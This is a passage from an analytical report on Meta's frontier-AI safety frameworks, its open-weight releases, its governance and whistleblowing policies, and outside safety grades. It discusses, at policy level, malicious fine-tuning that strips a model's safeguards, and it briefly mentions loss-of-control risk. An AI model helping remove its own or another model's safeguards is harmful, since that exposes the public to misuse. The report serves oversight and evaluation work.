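Stein-Perlman called this the best report on dangerous capabilities that Meta had published. He wasn't impressed by the tests themselves, but thought this might not matter much, since Meta only had to show that its model was weaker than others. It bothered him that the team had left out malicious fine-tuning, meaning retraining a model to remove its safeguards or make it more dangerous. The team had assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

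He called this "totally wrong", because one expert could retrain the model and publish the new weights for everyone else. He was less sure that correcting it would change the conclusion. He thought models generally didn't refuse the tasks in most of these tests, and that people could retrain the other open models too. The report gives some reason to doubt his point about refusals. In some hacking challenges, a model offered general advice instead of attempting the task, and the team thought safety training might be the cause.

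Meta also had a recent example to follow. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained a version of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even that version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk. Meta's team cited this work and said they intended to explore fine-tuning in future.

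The comparison with other open models is a good argument for this one release, because a weaker model gives an attacker little if a stronger one is already free to download. But the framework also allows Meta to release a model that is slightly better than the existing ones, as long as the uplift isn't "significant".

Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a virology test, and developers regard a gain of five points as insignificant. One company releases a model that scores 45%, a second company compares its own model, which scores 50%, with that one and releases it too, and so on. After ten releases the score is 90%, and no company has broken its rule. Gains this small would also be hard to detect, because the margins of error in Meta's virology test were between six and eight points.

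The baseline risk also can't come back down, because nobody can recall the models that set it, so one careless developer can raise it for everyone. Code World Model didn't raise it, since it was mostly weaker than the other models. But a rule against adding significant risk to the current level doesn't limit how high that level can eventually rise.

### The framework of April 2026

Meta replaced the policy in April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. These are the main differences:

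| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Test for "high" | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| Response to "high" | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Test for "critical" | The model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate this | The same, or further development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
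| Response to "critical" | Stop development until Meta finds adequate mitigations | Develop only if the risks are at acceptable levels |
| Baseline | Existing resources, including AI models | Mostly a world without advanced AI |
| Retraining tests before an open release | No explicit requirement | Required |

The section on loss of control addresses the complaint that Meta had considered only misuse. It covers cases where people can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment or monitor it in use.

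"Substantially contribute" is also a lower bar than "uniquely enable", because the model only has to be a material factor. Meta now gives some cut-offs for cybersecurity too, although it gave none when it explained Muse Spark's ratings. For example, a model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. One undetected, start-to-finish attack on a realistic corporate network would count towards a high rating.

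Meta largely closed the loophole about existing models. It now considers outcomes that people couldn't bring about "without access to general-purpose AI", and it compares the cyber scenarios with what would be feasible without frontier AI. So a dangerous model doesn't become acceptable just because a rival has released a similar one. But the appendix keeps the old definition of an uplift study, which still lets the control group use existing AI models. A study that followed this definition could again understate the risk.

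The change to Meta's duty to stop is harder to judge. Meta wrote in its change log that the response to a critical rating had gone from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than this wording suggests, because the old policy also let Meta resume once it had found adequate mitigations, and the new one still doesn't let it continue if it fails to reduce the risk. A model can also be rated critical earlier under the new policy, because of dangers that arise during development. But Meta dropped its explicit promise to pause while it investigates, which was valuable because Meta itself decides what level of risk is "acceptable".

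The most important addition for open weights is that Meta must train the model in the dangerous domains before release to estimate the most it could do. Meta must also consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. It left this test out for Code World Model. The test should be very hard to pass for a model that depends on refusals to get from "high" to "moderate".

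### Which weights does Meta publish now?

As of December 2026, Meta has both open and closed models. The Llama models and Code World Model have open weights. In August 2026, Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers.

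Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons. Outsiders can't tell from either reason what test result, if any, would have led Meta to withhold the weights.

Meta argues for openness on grounds of both freedom and safety. It wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that people should be able to run advanced models wherever they like, and that open releases help safety research across the field. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a broader case in *The Future is for Everyone*, calling a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warning against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. He also argued that open models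 become safer because more people can improve them, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay.

This is a reasonable argument against letting one company or government control the technology. It is weaker when applied to biological weapons, because a terrorist needs to succeed only once, and giving everyone else the same model doesn't necessarily help them stop an attack.

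Muse Spark Open, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), is the hardest case so far for Meta's policy. Meta had rated the two previous versions of Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. In April, it skipped malicious fine-tuning for Muse Spark on the grounds that users would not have the weights. Meta has now released the weights of Muse Spark Open, with support for further training.

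Meta said that it had given the open model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. It had assessed the model under a framework with another new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April rules may have changed by then. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results but doesn't explain how the safeguards would survive retraining. People could already download the weights when Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

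## Do other assessors agree about Meta, and what do they say of its governance?

Meta decides for itself whether each of its models is safe enough to release, and it decided that Muse Spark Open was. Its frameworks are therefore more useful if someone inside the company can stop a release and employees can safely report managers who break the rules.

In 2024, Stein-Perlman scored companies on internal governance, a category he left out of the 2025 scorecard. Companies got points for having a legal structure that let them put safety before profit, for their whistleblower policies, and for not using non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise the company. No reliable copy of Meta's score in this category has turned up.

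That year, Stein-Perlman also put questions directly to the companies, which he published in *Questions for labs*. He asked Meta what could lead it to stop releasing weights, and asked several companies whether they could promise not to use non-disparagement agreements. Only someone at Anthropic gave him substantive feedback. But he published the questions after just a week and hadn't tried hard to get replies, so Meta's silence doesn't mean much.

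Hendrycks thought the governance criteria favoured start-ups with unusual legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a non-profit controls OpenAI. Hendrycks argued that, in practice, public benefit status just makes a company harder to sue. He thought that procedures at older firms such as Microsoft and Google made it harder for a leader to act alone. He reckoned that half the points went to whistleblower policies and avoiding non-disparagement agreements, and none to having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

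This defence of large firms fits Meta poorly. Hendrycks himself wrote that Zuckerberg controlled the company so firmly that shareholders were unlikely to succeed in suing him for neglecting their interests. That control lets him put safety ahead of profit, but it also means shareholders can do little if he doesn't.

### Who could stop a release?

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has since looked for the kind of controls Hendrycks wanted. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies. They gave Meta's framework of February 2025 15% for governance, below the median of 20%. These are some of the items:

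| Governance item | Meta | Best company |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% (six companies) |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 25% | 90% (G42) |
| Committee that advises on risk decisions | 25% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 25% | 50% (three companies) |
| External audit | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
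| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |

Meta described how it makes release decisions as clearly as any other company, but it named almost no one independent who would check them. Stelling and colleagues counted only what each company wrote in its framework, so Meta may have checks that it didn't mention there. Microsoft, for example, got its 50% for stating that its ordinary internal audit applied to the framework.

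The big companies also scored lower on the controls Hendrycks prefers. Microsoft got 24% for governance and Google DeepMind 11%, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI.

Meta's 2025 framework gave senior staff the final decision, and the April 2026 version doesn't seem to have changed this much. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers complained that Meta still gave its board no power over deployment decisions. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its board could reverse management's decisions. Meta's directors could presumably intervene without a written procedure, but Zuckerberg's control makes them less likely to overrule him.

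### Whistleblowing

If managers ignored a dangerous test result, the public might learn of it only from an employee. The Future of Life Institute therefore rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each scored out of 10. Meta averaged 4.7, behind Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4) but ahead of xAI (1.0). Meta was the only company to get any credit for training staff in how to report concerns.

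Meta scored zero on whether it makes clear that non-disparagement agreements can't stop people from raising safety concerns. The other three leading companies scored between 7 and 9. The institute also gave zeros where it had no information, so Meta's score could reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a bad rule. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblower policies, but Meta described much of its own in answers to the institute's survey.

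Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for employees to report breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, anonymously if they wished. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, which could be awkward for an employee complaining about one of them. Meta got another zero because it had no separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

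The reviewers were more worried about Meta's record. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI #8*, Meta invoked an arbitration clause the day after it was published and obtained an emergency order against "disparaging" statements. She also can't promote the book, and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute also noted that the US National Labor Relations Board had ruled some of Meta's earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

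The book was about how Facebook operated, so the case doesn't show how Meta would treat someone who warned about a dangerous model. But an employee who knew of the case might well hesitate to give such a warning.

Whistleblowers have some legal protection whatever Meta's policy is. Hendrycks said in 2024 that California already protected them. A later state law, SB 53, forbids retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger from AI, though this protection wouldn't necessarily cover a book or an interview. The law also requires companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

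### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the 2026 index, its staff used public documents and a 35-question survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies, including Meta, answered the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode.

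Each expert graded only some of the six domains and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Meta came last of six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), and didn't respond when TIME asked for comment. It was fifth of seven in July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). That December it got another D (1.10), and Fortune (2025) listed it sixth of eight. In July 2026 it came fourth of nine. The numbers are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero:

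| Domain | Meta, Dec 2024 | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D- | C |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | C- | C |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D+ | C- |
| Information sharing | F | D | D+ | B- |
| **Overall** | **F (0.65)** | **D (1.06)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **C (2.01)** |

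The institute seems to round scores down when it converts them to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7. Meta's F for existential safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean that every reviewer gave it a zero.

Meta improved most in safety frameworks, where it went from no published policy to a fairly detailed one. Its rise from sixth place to fourth is weaker evidence of improvement, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai fell behind it. Even with its December score of 1.10, Meta would have come fourth in July 2026, since the next company scored 0.88.

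For risk assessment, Meta got the same grade as in 2024, although it had published far more about Muse Spark than about Llama 3. The reviewers acknowledged that Meta had done more internal and external testing, but noted that it had left out tests for manipulation. They may also expect more from companies than the 2024 panel did. They didn't see the Muse Spark 1.1 report or the release of Muse Spark Open, which both came after the June cut-off.

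The reviewers praised the threat modelling in Meta's framework but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also complained that Meta had weakened its promise to pause and didn't disclose its thresholds, though its April framework does give some thresholds for cybersecurity.

The existential safety domain covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers were pleased that Meta had begun to engage with these risks. But the institute found no Meta mentoring or grant programme for outside safety researchers, though the company had given outside evaluators early access to Muse Spark.

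The current harms grade is less relevant to Stein-Perlman's concerns. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and incidents with sexual chatbots. Without this grade, Meta's overall score would rise only to about 1.4.

### SaferAI and Stanford

Stelling and colleagues rated Meta more favorably. They gave its 2025 framework 21% overall, while scores for the twelve companies ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped write. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its score for Meta may no longer be 21%.

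The score comes from 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which partly explains why every company scored so low. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, because it set out concrete scenarios for how each catastrophe might happen.

Meta finished one point ahead of DeepMind, although Stein-Perlman had scored DeepMind about four times as high as Meta. Stelling and colleagues attributed this partly to Meta's firmer wording, since DeepMind often wrote only that it "may" do something. But the two companies' scores for the three areas other than governance add up to the same total, so Meta's lead comes from governance, where both scored poorly, Meta at 15% and DeepMind at 11%.

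These scores are compatible with Stein-Perlman's much harsher verdict on the same framework, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made certain commitments, not how well those commitments would work. Meta could describe its threat scenarios better than any other company and still set the threshold for acting on them too high.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave Meta 31 out of 100 in December 2025, measures disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from the same edition, includes questions about how xAI acquires its training data and which public datasets it uses most. A company can earn points by answering such questions whether or not its models are safe. Meta's low score is still interesting because the company argues for openness, and publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data it was trained on.

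### How far do the verdicts agree?

Because these assessments use scales that aren't comparable, the last column compares them by Meta's rank among the five companies they all cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

| Assessment | Main subject | Meta's rank | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Action on extreme risks | 4th of 7 | 4th |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | AI safety in general | 5th of 7 | 5th |
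| Stelling and colleagues, on the 2025 framework | Written commitments | 4th of 12 | 3rd |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI safety in general | 4th of 9 | 4th |

All the assessors put Meta clearly behind Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman and the institute disagreed about whether Meta was better than xAI. The institute graded xAI higher for governance, which Stein-Perlman no longer scored, and for sharing information.

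Stein-Perlman and the institute disagreed most about Meta's plans and policies. Stein-Perlman gave Meta zero for planning, while frameworks were Meta's best domain in the institute's 2026 index. Research earned Meta most of its points from Stein-Perlman, but the institute gave Meta an F in the domain that includes research. That grade also reflects Meta's strategy and internal monitoring.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assessors relied on much the same public documents and borrowed from each other. The institute counted safety publications using Stein-Perlman's list up to July 2025, which its staff extended to May 2026. It counted 9 from Meta, 46 from Anthropic, 40 from DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. If Hendrycks was right that Stein-Perlman overlooked Meta's alignment papers, and the list still omits some, the institute's count probably omits them too.

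The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a page of scores from its July 2025 index, gives Meta 15%. Stelling and colleagues give the same figure, and the two scores should be counted as one finding. The institute also took its criteria for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. In 2026 it left all the scoring to its own reviewers.

The assessors also have similar worries. One of the institute's indicators, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. None of these assessments is a neutral second opinion for someone who thinks that fears of extreme risk are overblown or that open weights make the world safer.

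The judgements themselves were more independent than the evidence. Neither SaferAI nor the institute's reviewers shared Stein-Perlman's view that Meta's framework was nearly worthless.
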